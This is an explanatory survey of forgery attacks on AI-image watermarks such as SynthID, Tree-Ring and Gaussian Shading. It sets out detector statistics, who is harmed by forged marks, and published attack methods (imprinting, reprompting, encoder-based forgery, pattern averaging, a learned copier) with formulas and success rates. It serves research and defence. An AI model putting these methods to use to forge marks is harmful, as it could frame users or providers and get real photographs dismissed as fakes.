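# Forgery and spoofing attacks on AI-image watermarks

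## What an image watermark asserts and what a forged one damages

An AI-image watermark is an invisible signal that an image service adds to the pictures it produces so that software can recognise them later. The company that runs the service (the provider) holds a matching detector, and anyone with access to it can check whether a picture from the internet carries the provider's mark. A positive result is a claim that the provider's system generated or edited the picture. It does not indicate whether the scene in the picture took place.

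A forgery attack, which many researchers call spoofing, makes that statement false. The attacker takes an image that the provider's model didn't generate, such as a news photograph or an abusive image from another model, and alters it until the provider's detector finds the provider's watermark in it.

Removal of AI watermarks is a more familiar worry than forgery, and Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) explain why in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*. A traditional watermark, such as one on a banknote, marks its carrier as genuine, so it has to be hard to forge. An AI watermark marks its carrier as synthetic, and most people with a motive to tamper want to remove it. Their list of what a good AI watermark needs includes reliable detection, undiminished quality and resistance to removal, but not resistance to forgery. They also observe that a digital signature should break when someone alters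 the signed document, while an AI watermark should survive considerable alteration. That tolerance helps forgers, because a detector that allows for cropping and compression accepts many images that the provider never issued in that exact form, and a forger needs to produce only one of them.

### How a detector decides

Many image watermarks carry a short message, a string of zeros and ones that identifies the provider or one of its users. The detector reads a string of the same length from any picture, marked or not, and counts the bits that match the expected message. In an unmarked picture, each bit matches about half the time by chance, so the provider has to set a threshold for the number of matching bits. The threshold determines the false positive rate (FPR), the share of unmarked images that the detector wrongly reports as marked when nobody is attacking it.

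Take a 40-bit message. Luck alone gives 20 matching bits on average. The chance of k or more matches is the number of 40-bit strings that agree with the message in at least k places, divided by the number of all 40-bit strings:

FPR(k) = (C(40, k) + C(40, k+1) + … + C(40, 40)) / 2⁴⁰

Here C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of 40. The result is 7.7% for k = 25 and 4.0% for k = 26. A provider that wants to keep chance matches below 5% must therefore require at least 26 matching bits, a bit accuracy of 65%.

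A 5% false-alarm rate is far too high for public use. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports Google's figure of one million verification requests a day for SynthID, Google's watermark. If half of those concerned unmarked pictures, a 4% rate would produce 20,000 false alarms daily. Requiring 35 of 40 bits to match lowers the rate to about 0.7 in a million, but the detector then misses more genuine marks. Compression and resizing flip bits, and a genuine mark with six damaged bits would now fail.

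Identifying a user is harder than identifying a provider, because the detector compares the extracted string with every user's message, and each comparison could produce a false match. With a million users and a threshold of 35 matching bits out of 40, an unmarked picture has about an even chance of matching somebody. Longer messages solve this. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a 256-bit watermark and counts it as present when at least 75% of the bits, or 192, match. If each bit extracted from an unmarked picture were a fair coin flip, that would happen less than once in a quadrillion images. Real decoders don't produce perfectly random bits, so a careful provider also measures the false-match rate on a large set of real photographs.

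Susser and colleagues describe a detector's output as a p-value, the probability of a match this strong if the provider's watermarking had played no part. A tiny p-value is strong evidence against a chance match, but it doesn't show whether somebody put the mark there on purpose.

### Two families of watermark

A post-hoc watermark is a faint change the provider makes to an image's pixels after the image is generated. Typically, one neural network writes a message into the image and another, trained alongside it, reads the message back, even after compression or cropping. Nemecek and colleagues classify SynthID's image watermark as post-hoc, along with the academic systems StegaStamp and TrustMark.

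The other family depends on how diffusion models, the type behind most image generators, turn noise into a picture. A diffusion model starts from an array of random numbers. A neural network, guided by the user's text prompt, repeatedly estimates the noise in the array and removes a little of it until a picture is left. Many models do this on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. If the procedure adds no fresh randomness, the same starting noise and prompt always produce the same picture. This also makes inversion possible, which means running the steps approximately backwards from a finished picture to estimate its starting noise. The estimate is rough, because whoever inverts the picture seldom knows the prompt and every backward step adds some error, but a strong pattern in the starting noise survives inversion.

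A latent-noise watermark is a pattern that the provider plants in the starting noise. The model turns that noise into a picture, and the detector inverts the picture to estimate the noise and looks for the pattern. Tree-Ring, an early scheme, draws rings in the frequency spectrum of the noise. Gaussian Shading uses the bits of a secret message to choose which part of the bell curve each random number comes from, so the noise still looks ordinary. These schemes add no separate layer to the pixels that an attacker could remove, which seemed a great advantage. But inversion also works tolerably well with a model other than the provider's, and Müller and colleagues used this to forge watermarks.

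### Forgery and its lookalikes

A detector can mislead people even when no one has forged a watermark. If someone removes a watermark, the detector can miss the image, and the public loses a warning. A detector can also raise a false alarm without any attacker. Rijo reports that Google acknowledges in the guidance for its public detector that, in very rare cases, it can flag content that never had a watermark. Engineers can measure and reduce such errors, but the frequency of forgeries depends on how many people choose to make them.

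The most awkward case that resembles forgery is a real photograph with a genuine AI watermark. In September 2026 social media users shared a picture of Shabana Mahmood, the British home secretary, in a green coat with a keffiyeh as a hijab. The fact-checking charity Full Fact found the original, in which Mahmood wears neither. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) cites a SynthID mark from OpenAI's tools as evidence of the edit. The detector was right, and so was the conclusion that the picture had been altered. If a photographer instead used an AI editor to tidy the background of a true picture, the detector would still be right, but a viewer who took "AI" to mean "this never happened" would be wrong. An opponent of the photographer could also deliberately run the true picture through an AI editor and circulate the result, which no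 defence against forgery would catch because the mark is real.

### What an attacker may have

The difficulty of forging a watermark depends on what the attacker starts with. The minimum is one watermarked image, called the reference image, which anyone can save from a social media feed. A single reference image is enough to forge the watermarks of several latent-noise schemes.

An attacker with thousands of marked images can use averaging or a trained network to isolate the mark, or the part of it that repeats across them. Collecting the images takes time and a subscription. Pairs of the same picture with and without the mark are more useful, because in post-hoc schemes, which add the mark to a finished image, the difference between the two is the mark. A service that generates images normally releases only the marked version, so pairs usually come from marking software that attackers can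 run themselves, or from services that mark pictures customers upload. Researchers have tried this general kind of copying on InvisMark, a Microsoft watermark, and there is a claim to have reverse-engineered SynthID.

Access to the detector also helps an attacker, who can test each attempt and keep the ones that work. A detector that returns a score reveals more than one that returns yes or no, because a rising score shows that the last change helped. Google's public portal returns only "detected" or "not detected", imposes daily limits, and bans bulk checks by software in its terms. Those limits slow down a search by trial and error but don't stop it. According to Maldita.es' *SynthID* (2026), a guide by Spanish fact-checkers, Google warns that someone who tries many transformations may find one after which the mark goes undetected. That warning concerns removal, but a forger can use repeated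 queries too.

### Who bears the damage

If the message identifies a user, a forged mark can frame that user. The attacker saves a picture that the victim made and posted, copies its mark onto an illegal or vile image, and lets others run the detector. The victim then has to prove that they didn't make the image, against what looks like technical evidence that they did. A low false-positive rate makes this harder, because a provider can truthfully tell a court that the odds of a chance match are one in a billion, even though that figure doesn't account for forgery.

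A forged mark can harm a provider in the same way. Someone can make an abusive image with an open model that has no safeguards, then add a well-known company's mark. The company's own detector will find the mark, which is evidence that the company's model made the image. The company's best defense is that outsiders can forge its mark, but everyone caught by a genuine mark will then make the same claim.

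A forged watermark can also harm a photographer by getting a real picture dismissed as AI. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that dishonest people gain once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, because they can then dismiss true recordings as fake. A forged watermark lets a politician support such a denial by inviting journalists to check the picture on the provider's own website. In *Novel Vulnerability Report*, Berg (2026), writing as a photographer whose picture Google's Gemini chatbot had flagged, calls a false AI label a "digital scarlet letter" and expects agencies to reject such work and platforms to suppress it automatically.

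### What a positive result is worth

Everyone else who relies on the detector loses too, and here it is possible to put rough numbers on the loss. The value of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. For a watermark detector that almost always finds genuine marks, this is roughly

LR ≈ 1 / (FPR + f)

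where f is the share of real photographs that carry a successful forged mark. With an FPR of one in a million and no forgeries, a positive result is worth about 1,000,000 to 1. Let one real photograph in a thousand carry a forged mark and the value falls to about 1,000 to 1. Engineers cannot win the difference back by improving the detector's threshold. An FPR of one in a billion still leaves 1,000 to 1, since f now makes up nearly the whole denominator.

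One in a thousand is also the wrong figure for disputed pictures. Attackers choose pictures that people are already fighting over, so the share with forged marks could be far higher among them. If it is one in ten, a positive result is worth only 10 to 1. Suppose an editor thinks, before the check, that a disputed photograph has a one-in-five chance of being AI-made. A result worth 1,000,000 to 1 settles the question for practical purposes. At 1,000 to 1, the probability rises to 99.6%, which is still good enough to print. At 10 to 1, it rises only to 71%, which is too low to justify publishing an accusation. These shares are illustrative, but whatever the true shares are, forgery weakens the detector most on the pictures people most want to check.

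### How much now rests on these marks

The amount of content marked with SynthID, the watermark Google introduced in 2023, has grown fast. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* put the total at over 20 billion items. By 19 May 2026 the company counted more than 100 billion images and videos, according to Rijo, and by October more than 180 billion, according to *Google開放AI浮水印偵測 查不到就是真照片？* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026, and Nvidia and the Korean internet company Kakao also use it.

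On 7 October 2026, Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced that Google was opening a standalone checking platform to the public. Previously, only selected journalists, researchers and media professionals could use it. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account can log in, and that the portal recognises marks from all four companies, with Apple's to follow. Simons also writes that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file, which fairly describes how most people will read a positive result.

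Fact-checkers already use SynthID watermarks in public. When a picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread on Reddit and X, Snopes found a SynthID mark in it and declared it AI-generated. TNW's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* attributes the detection to the mark's survival through repeated screenshots. The watermark worked as its makers intended, but each such success also makes a forged mark more credible.

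Published accuracy figures are of little use for judging the risk of forgery. In their October 2025 paper on SynthID-Image, Gowal and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SynthID-O, a variant for outside partners. According to Rijo, SynthID-O detected 99.72% of marks under worst-case transformations at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. If no one forges marks, a positive result at that setting multiplies the odds that an image was watermarked by just under 1,000. These figures do not transfer directly to the public portal, whose documents give no accuracy rates.

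Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable form, though Susser and colleagues note several broad exceptions. Maldita.es reports that the obligations took effect on 2 August 2026 and that they, together with a Californian transparency law, require AI developers to offer the public a detector. A mark is of little use to the public if nobody can check it, but a public detector also means that forgers will usually have one to test their forgeries on.

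### Disputed results and detector errors

Several real pictures have already received labels that were wrong or that their owners dispute. None of the following cases is known to involve a forged watermark, but they show how a false attribution can affect a picture's owner.

Full Fact (2026) reported on 21 October 2026, two weeks after the portal opened, that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The politicians denied this. Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that something needed fixing but does not show whether AI was used on each image. The denials are also weak evidence, because an assistant or a phone app could have edited a photo without the politician knowing.

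*Warning*, which Schenk wrote for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, documents a much clearer error. Schenk tested Gemini with an image of a robot that it had generated, a phone photograph of a real fact-checker, and a short video of each. In each of four Gemini chats, he asked about a real file and an AI file, in varying order. Every time, Gemini repeated the first file's result for the second, so it labelled a real photograph as AI if he had uploaded an AI picture first. Schenk suspected that the fault was in the link between the detector and the chatbot, so the watermark probably did not cause the error. On 16 July 2026 Google told Lead Stories that it had fixed the problem worldwide, and the error did not recur in the site's own tests.

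The Intercept (2026) had encountered a similar problem in January when it used Gemini to check a White House picture of an activist, doctored to show her crying. The first result was that Google's AI had made the picture, the second that it was authentic, and the third that Google's AI had not made it, so a fact-checker who ran only one check could have published any of the three.

### When signed metadata contradicts the mark

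Berg says the flagged photograph began as a raw file from a Canon camera and went through ordinary adjustments in Adobe Lightroom, with no generative tools. Gemini nevertheless attributed most or all of it to Google AI. Berg thinks the detector misread the sharp edges that manual masking leaves, but this is a guess made partly in conversation with Gemini, and a fault in the chatbot would also explain the result. Apparently unlike the other pictures, this one also carried a valid manifest in the C2PA format, an industry standard for signed metadata. The manifest listed the manual edits, so the two provenance systems gave opposite answers about the file.

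Nemecek and colleagues studied the reverse of this conflict. A valid C2PA signature proves that nobody has changed the metadata since a particular key signed it, but not that the metadata is true, and watermark detectors ignore metadata. An AI picture can therefore pass through a signing tool that records only a human edit and come out with a valid manifest and an intact AI watermark, each of which passes its own check. They call the result an "authenticated fake". They propose an audit that reads both signals together, which correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including compressed, cropped and simulated-screenshot copies.

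All the test images derived from 500 pictures that the team had generated with Stable Diffusion XL, an open diffusion model. Every watermark in that collection therefore correctly marked an image as AI-generated, and whenever the watermark and the manifest conflicted, the manifest was misleading. A photograph with a genuine camera signature and a forged watermark would produce the same conflict, and the audit would classify it as an authenticated fake. Berg proposed the reverse rule to Google, under which a manifest with a documented editing history would clear a photographer whose picture the detector had flagged. Google's vulnerability programme rejected the proposal. The rule would have cleared Berg's picture, but also the AI images that Nemecek and colleagues laundered.

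## Forging latent-noise watermarks with another model

An attacker can copy a latent-noise watermark from a single picture, using a publicly available diffusion model. This is possible because of what the two best-known schemes, Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, hide in the starting noise and what their detectors look for.

### Tree-Ring: rings in the frequencies

Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, write the mark into the Fourier transform of the noise. A Fourier transform describes an array of numbers as a sum of waves, from slow changes across the whole array to fine grain, and lists the strength of each wave. The provider overwrites a disc around the slowest waves with a secret key made of concentric rings, each with a constant value, and leaves everything outside the disc random. The provider then converts the array back into noise and generates the picture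 as usual.

The detector inverts a picture, takes the Fourier transform of the recovered noise and measures how far the values in the disc lie from the key:

η = (1/σ²) Σ |kᵢ − yᵢ|²

Here kᵢ is the key's value at position i, yᵢ is the value the detector found there, and σ² is the average squared magnitude of the yᵢ values. A small η means a close match. An unmarked picture should invert to ordinary Gaussian noise, so its η should follow a non-central chi-squared distribution. The detector uses this distribution to compute a p-value and reports a watermark if p falls below a threshold. Tree-Ring carries no message, so the detector can only report whether the watermark is present or absent.

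Wen and colleagues did include a "Forger" in their threat model, but this character only tries to remove the mark.

### Gaussian Shading: a message in the signs

In *Gaussian Shading*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) wanted a mark that could also identify a user. For a 512-pixel-square picture from Stable Diffusion, the starting noise consists of 16,384 numbers and the message has 256 bits. The provider repeats the message 64 times, so that there is one bit for each number, and encrypts the result so that it looks random. Each encrypted bit then sets the sign of one number, negative for 0 and positive for 1. The size of the number still comes at random from the bell curve. Without the key, nobody can practically tell this noise from ordinary noise, and Yang and colleagues prove that the pictures therefore lose no quality.

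To read the message, the detector inverts the picture to recover its latent noise, decrypts the signs of the noise values, and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit. It then finds the user whose message matches the most bits. With 100,000 users and a false positive rate of one in a million, at least 181 of the 256 bits (70.7%) must match.

The vote lets the scheme tolerate many sign errors, and it helps a forger's poor copy as much as a compressed original. If inversion gets only 55% of the signs right, where guessing would get 50%, and the errors are independent, the vote still recovers about 79% of the message, which is more than enough.

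### What the key does not protect

Inversion needs an image and a diffusion model, but works without the watermark key or a text prompt. The secrecy of the provider's model was supposed to stop outsiders from recovering the noise.

Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, showed that this secrecy protects very little. A different model, even one with another architecture, inverts a picture to noise close enough to the original for the pattern to survive. The attacker copies all of the noise, so they don't need to know which part is the mark. Encryption stops an outsider from composing a new Gaussian Shading message, but a copied message decrypts just as well as the original. Copying from one picture worked even though Müller and colleagues drew a new encryption key for every picture. This is the secure way to run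 the scheme, and it defeats attacks that average many marked pictures.

### Imprinting: marking an existing picture

Imprinting suits an attacker who already has a picture to discredit, such as a news photograph. They begin with a reference image that some other user made with the provider's service. The proxy model, Stable Diffusion 2.1 in these experiments, compresses it to a latent and inverts the latent to an estimate of the starting noise. The attacker also compresses the cover image, and then searches for a change to the cover's latent that brings its inverted noise close to the reference's. The search minimises this loss function:

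L(δ) = ‖ I(z + δ) − n ‖₂

Here z is the cover image's latent, δ is the change to it, I is inversion with the proxy model, n is the noise recovered from the reference image, and the double bars mean straight-line distance. At each step, the attacker's software calculates how each number in δ affects the distance and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. After the last step, the proxy's decoder turns the altered latent into pixels.

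The formula uses neither the provider's model nor its key. The attacker assumes that if the proxy inverts the altered picture to the stolen noise, the provider's model will invert it to similar noise.

Faces and lettering are the first parts of a photograph to look distorted. Passing the photograph through an encoder and decoder is enough to distort small faces and text, and imprinting concentrates its changes on edges. Müller and colleagues therefore add a mask. The attacker selects the regions to protect, resets δ to zero there after every step, and pastes the original pixels back at the end, so that the rest of the picture carries the mark. This helps a forger because viewers of a disputed photograph look hardest at the faces and text.

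### Reprompting: a new picture from stolen noise

Reprompting needs no cover image. The attacker recovers the noise from the reference image and uses the proxy model to generate a new image from that noise with a prompt of their own. The new image can look nothing like the reference, but because it was generated from nearly the same noise, the provider's detector finds the watermark when it inverts the image. Reprompting cannot make a real photograph look synthetic, but an attacker can use it to frame a provider or a user.

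If the first forgery fails, the attacker can try another prompt. With Gaussian Shading, the attacker can also change the noise, because the detector reads only the sign of each number. For example, the attacker can replace a recovered value of −0.8 with −1.7, or any other negative number drawn from the lower half of the bell curve, and it still stands for an encrypted 0. Redrawing every number this way gives the proxy model new noise, and so produces a different picture, but keeps every recovered bit, including those the proxy got wrong. This doesn't work on Tree-Ring, because its rings depend on the sizes of the numbers as well as their signs.

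### How often the forgeries passed

Müller and colleagues attacked four target models, each with both the Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading watermarks. The targets were the team's own version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, retrained on anime pictures, and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), PixArt-Σ and FLUX.1. The last two use a transformer instead of the U-Net, the older network design in the Stable Diffusion models. For imprinting, the team paired 100 marked pictures from each target with 100 ordinary photographs and ran 150 steps. For basic reprompting, they used 1,000 marked pictures per target and prompts for harmful content. They also ran a version on 100 pictures per target that made three candidates for each Tree-Ring picture and nine for each Gaussian Shading picture, and counted a success if any candidate passed.

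The table gives the share of forgeries that the provider's detector accepted, at a false positive rate of one in a million for Gaussian Shading and 1% for Tree-Ring. In the reprompting columns, the figure after the arrow is for several tries.

| Target model | Imprinting, Gaussian Shading | Imprinting, Tree-Ring | Reprompting, Gaussian Shading | Reprompting, Tree-Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (anime) | 100% | 100% | 98.3% → 100% | 89.6% → 100% |
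| SDXL | 100% | 99% | 99.5% → 100% | 96.8% → 100% |
| PixArt-Σ | 96% | 84% | 93.4% → 100% | 87.5% → 99% |
| FLUX.1 | 95% | 23% | 65.6% → 88% | 12.8% → 35% |

Whenever the detector accepted a forged Gaussian Shading watermark, it also identified which of 100,000 users was the one whose picture had served as the reference.

The Tree-Ring results use a much looser threshold, too loose for a public service. The scores on FLUX.1 are low partly because the watermark was weaker to begin with. Tree-Ring writes its rings into one channel of the latent, and FLUX.1 has sixteen channels while the other models have four. Still, 23% is far above the 1% expected by chance.

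The figures for several tries assume that the attacker can check each candidate on a detector. An attacker without one would have to publish all the candidates, not knowing whether any would pass.

Reprompting took 30 seconds to two minutes on a single data-centre graphics card, and imprinting took 25 to 40 minutes. Tamim, Toufique and Islam (2026), in *Forging Tree-Ring*, repeated the reprompting attack on SDXL with free online hardware, taking less than six minutes per forgery. The detector accepted five of their six forgeries, all six genuine watermarked pictures and none of the six unmarked ones. Six trials with a single key are too few to estimate the success rate precisely (the 95% interval runs from 44% to 97%), but they show that the attack works outside the laboratory that invented it.

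### The damage to the picture

Imprinting alters the image, and the damage is usually measured by PSNR, which expresses the average pixel error in decibels. Higher values mean smaller errors. The June 2025 version of Müller and colleagues' paper corrects a data-processing mistake in their earlier PSNR figures and gives about 20 dB after 150 steps on all four targets. At 20 dB the typical error is a tenth of the full brightness range, which is a lot for an image that is supposed to pass as the original. They attribute this to slightly shifted edges, which produce large pixel differences that viewers barely notice. Based on LPIPS, a measure designed to approximate human judgement of similarity, they consider the images acceptable up to about 100 steps.

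On SDXL with Gaussian Shading, 99% of forgeries passed after 20 steps, with a PSNR of about 23 dB. On FLUX.1, only 26% passed after 20 steps and 66% after 50. An attack on a model less similar to the attacker's therefore takes longer and degrades the image more. Even ten steps against FLUX.1 lowered PSNR to about 24.5 dB, which suggests that encoding and decoding the image causes much of the damage, before the mark has had much effect.

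### Which models give each other away

To test how much the choice of proxy matters, Müller and colleagues ran reprompting on all 49 pairings of seven models. When Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Waifu Diffusion (a community retraining of Stable Diffusion 1.4) served as proxies for one another, the forged Gaussian Shading marks reached nearly 100% bit accuracy, as expected for closely related models. More surprisingly, the attack also transferred well for Mitsua Diffusion One and Common Canvas, which have the same architecture but were trained from scratch on other data.

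Similarities between models' autoencoders, which translate between pixels and latents, partly explain why these attacks work. Developers often reuse autoencoders. Common Canvas has the same one as Stable Diffusion 2.1, and those of SDXL and PixArt-Σ are very similar. Across the seven models, attacks tended to work best when the two autoencoders gave similar latents for the same photographs. But forgeries also transfer easily between Mitsua and Common Canvas, whose autoencoders differ, so there must be another factor, which Müller and colleagues don't claim to know. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) argues that a mismatched proxy always leaves some distortion that the attacker cannot remove.

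Retraining a public model to make it more different gave only limited protection against forgery in the anime experiment. Further training weakened the forgeries, but the effect levelled off after about 4,000 steps, with average scores still past the detection thresholds. Changing the sampler, the procedure that carries out the denoising steps, made SDXL's watermark harder to forge, but SDXL's own detector also recovered genuine marks much less reliably.

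### Why a stricter threshold fails

Forged marks are usually weaker than fresh genuine ones, so requiring a closer match would help reject forgeries when the pictures are unaltered. In the SDXL trials by Tamim and colleagues, the median p-value was about 10⁻³⁷ for genuine pictures and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for forgeries. A threshold of 10⁻⁶ would have kept every genuine picture and rejected at least half of the forgeries.

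Pictures on the internet have usually been altered, though. Müller and colleagues took 1,000 genuine pictures from each of two targets, the anime model and PixArt-Σ, and applied JPEG compression, noise, brightness changes, slight rotation and cropping. After some of these changes, the genuine pictures scored no better than the forgeries. Any threshold strict enough to exclude the forgeries would also have rejected genuine pictures that had only been compressed or cropped. The main reason to put the watermark in the noise was to help it survive such changes.

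Tightening the detection threshold for Gaussian Shading also helps less than the tiny error rates suggest. Lowering the false positive rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁶ raises the required bit accuracy only from 70.7% to 78.9%. Imprinted forgeries against FLUX.1, the hardest target, averaged 81%, so the provider would still accept many of them.

### A shorter route through the encoder

Both attacks so far need a complete proxy model. *Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image* (Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs only the proxy's encoder. The researchers start from the fact that one noise array can yield any number of pictures under different prompts, so many different pictures invert to the same starting noise. Each watermark should then have a whole region of latents that the detector accepts. To check this, they generated 1,000 pictures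 with one watermark and 1,000 without, and found that a flat boundary separated the two sets of latents perfectly. Moving an unmarked latent across the boundary made the detector report a mark.

An attacker with one reference image can't map the region, but the reference itself lies inside it. So the attack alters the cover image's pixels until the encoder gives it nearly the same latent as the reference:

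minimise ‖ E(x + δ) − E(w) ‖₂ + λ ‖δ‖₂

Here E is the encoder, x the cover image, w the reference image and δ the change to the pixels. The second term penalises visible changes, with weight λ. This attack compares the two images before inversion, rather than after it as imprinting does, so the attacker never has to run a denoising network. If the latents nearly match, the provider's inversion should map both to similar noise. The cover image can keep its appearance because small, well-chosen pixel changes can move its latent a long way.

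Across 200 image pairs, forgery succeeded in 79% to 94% of cases for Tree-Ring and 97% to 100% for Gaussian Shading, depending on the target and how much visible change the attacker allowed. It succeeded in at least 97% of cases for RingID and WIND, two later schemes that also mark the starting noise. Jain and colleagues suggest that watermarks that can carry more information are easier to forge because they leave a stronger signal in the image.

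These numbers somewhat overstate the attack's success. For Tree-Ring, success meant a p-value below 0.05, a looser test than the 1% rate that Müller and colleagues used. The attack targeted Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 with version 1.4's encoder as the proxy, and encoders in that family produce very similar latents. It is unknown whether the shortcut would work against FLUX.1, whose latents have sixteen channels. The evidence on picture quality is mixed. PSNR was 27 to 34 dB, much better than for imprinting, but LPIPS was worse at the strongest settings. In *SemBind*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) judged the shortcut faster but weaker on both quality and success, and chose imprinting and reprompting for their own tests.

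*Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a way to put a stolen watermark on a cover image without the effort of a step-by-step search. A diffusion model regenerates the image with the mark in it.

### Later schemes and newer generators

Before testing their defence, Zhang and colleagues attacked the unprotected watermarks, in effect independently checking Müller's results. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the target and either the same model or version 1.5 as the proxy, 150 steps of imprinting succeeded in essentially every case. This held for Tree-Ring even at a nominal false positive rate of one in a million, so the loose threshold in the original experiments does not explain the attack's success against closely related models.

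The tests also included two newer schemes with stronger cryptography, PRC and Gaussian Shading++. Both come with a proof that nobody without the key can distinguish marked pictures from unmarked ones, even with many samples to study. These proofs are about detecting the mark, which a forger who copies all the noise doesn't need to do. Imprinting succeeded against both schemes almost every time. On the two main prompt sets, reprompting succeeded in 93% to 95% of cases for PRC and 57% to 91% for Gaussian Shading++.

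When the target was FLUX.1 and the proxy was Stable Diffusion 2.1, the imprinting attack forged Gaussian Shading watermarks in 92% to 94% of cases and the reprompting attack did so in 47% to 78%, close to what Müller and colleagues had found. FLUX.1, released in 2024, is the newest generator either team tested. Both teams added the watermarks to open models themselves, so their results apply to the schemes and not to any company's live service. SynthID is a post-hoc watermark, so it has no pattern in the starting noise for these attacks to copy.

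## Learning a watermark's pattern and copying it

To copy a post-hoc watermark, a forger has to work out what the provider added to the pixels. The forger can't read this directly from a marked picture, because the watermark is mixed with the much stronger original image. Researchers have separated the two using thousands of marked pictures, and more recently using only one.

### Averaging many pictures

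The simplest method is to average. At any given pixel, one picture shows sky and another shows hair, and over many pictures this content blurs into a dull grey. A pattern that is the same in every picture survives. Yang, Ci and colleagues (2024), in *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking*, estimate the mark as

ŵ = (1/n) (Σ xᵢ − Σ uᵢ)

where the xᵢ are n marked pictures and the uᵢ are n unmarked ones. Subtracting the unmarked average removes whatever pictures have in common anyway, such as brighter upper halves. The forger then adds ŵ to a cover image.

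Suppose the brightness at one pixel varies by about 50 grey levels from picture to picture, and the mark shifts it by 2. Averaging n unrelated pictures divides the variation by √n. After 100 pictures it is still 5 levels, which hides the mark, but after 5,000 it is about 0.7. Subtracting the average of unmarked pictures adds that average's own error, which raises the total to about 1, still below the mark's shift of 2.

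Using more pictures doesn't remove differences between the marked and unmarked sets other than the watermark. A forger who lacks the unmarked originals has to subtract ordinary photographs instead, so any average difference between AI pictures and photographs ends up in the estimate of the watermark.

Averaging also works only if the mark is nearly the same in every picture. When Yang, Ci and colleagues subtracted the averaged pattern to remove marks, schemes that adapt the mark to each picture kept an accuracy above 95%. Tree-Ring did not, even though its rings are in the starting noise rather than the pixels. The generator turns the rings into faint ripples that recur in every picture.

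Müller and colleagues ran the averaging attack on their four target models, using 5,000 watermarked images for each. It forged Tree-Ring watermarks in 90% to 100% of cases. On FLUX.1 the success rate was 90%, compared with 23% for their own imprinting attack, probably because averaging pixels doesn't require a proxy model that resembles the target. But all 5,000 images must carry the same ring pattern, and averaging only ten images leaves visible traces of the rings in the forgery.

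### Why the sources disagree about Gaussian Shading

In the same tests, averaging never forged or removed Gaussian Shading. But Yang, Ci and colleagues had removed it by subtracting the averaged pattern, which cut the scheme's bit accuracy to 56%, close to chance. The two teams had set up the encryption differently.

Gaussian Shading encrypts its message with a secret key and a nonce, a number meant to be used only once. If the provider reuses both for the same user, the encrypted bits are the same every time, and so are the signs of the starting noise. A position that is always positive then averages about 0.8 over many pictures. With a new nonce for each picture, the sign varies at random and the average approaches zero, leaving no pattern to extract. Müller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier test's reuse of the key and nonce.

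*Towards A Correct Usage of Cryptography in Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Thietke, Müller and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the cipher is secure and each picture gets a fresh nonce, nobody without the key can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, however many they have seen. If the provider reuses the nonce, someone who has seen one marked picture can recognise the next almost every time. Reuse also makes a user's pictures more alike.

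Providers have a practical reason to reuse nonces anyway. The picture doesn't carry its nonce in readable form, so the provider has to store every nonce it has used and try them all at each check. A service that has issued a billion pictures would need up to a billion trial decryptions to check one. According to *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026), deployments often use a small pool of nonces or a fixed one per session instead. Whether averaging pictures reveals Gaussian Shading's pattern therefore depends on whether the provider reuses nonces, which outsiders cannot see. PRC avoids the problem by embedding the nonce in the picture in a form that survives damage.

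### A generator that learns the mark

Averaging recovers only a fixed pattern. In *WMCopier*, Dong, Shuai and colleagues (2025) instead train a diffusion model on marked pictures, and this model can learn a mark that changes with the content. The attacker needs no access to the provider's software and doesn't need to know which scheme the provider uses.

A diffusion model learns what its training pictures look like. If all of them carry the same message, the model learns the mark along with skin, grass and brickwork, as part of what a normal picture contains. The attacker takes a clean photograph, runs it partway towards noise, and lets the model denoise it. At each step the model nudges the photograph towards the pictures it knows, which includes nudging it towards the mark. Going all the way to noise would wreck the photograph, but the mark forms in the last, least noisy steps, so going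 partway is enough. A final stage adjusts the pixels to strengthen the mark while keeping them close to the original:

maximise log p(x) − λ ‖x − x₀‖²

Here x₀ is the clean photograph, x is the forgery, p(x) is the probability the model assigns to a picture like x, and λ is the weight on keeping x close to x₀.

Dong and colleagues trained their attack on 5,000 pictures for each of four open schemes. Three of these, DWT-DCT, HiDDeN and RivaGAN, are post-hoc, while the fourth, Stable Signature, builds the mark into the last stage of the generator. The forgeries averaged 94.6% bit accuracy, and the detector accepted 97.4% of them. With the same kind of access, averaging reached 54.5% bit accuracy and 11.3% acceptance. The forgeries looked good, with a PSNR of about 33 dB.

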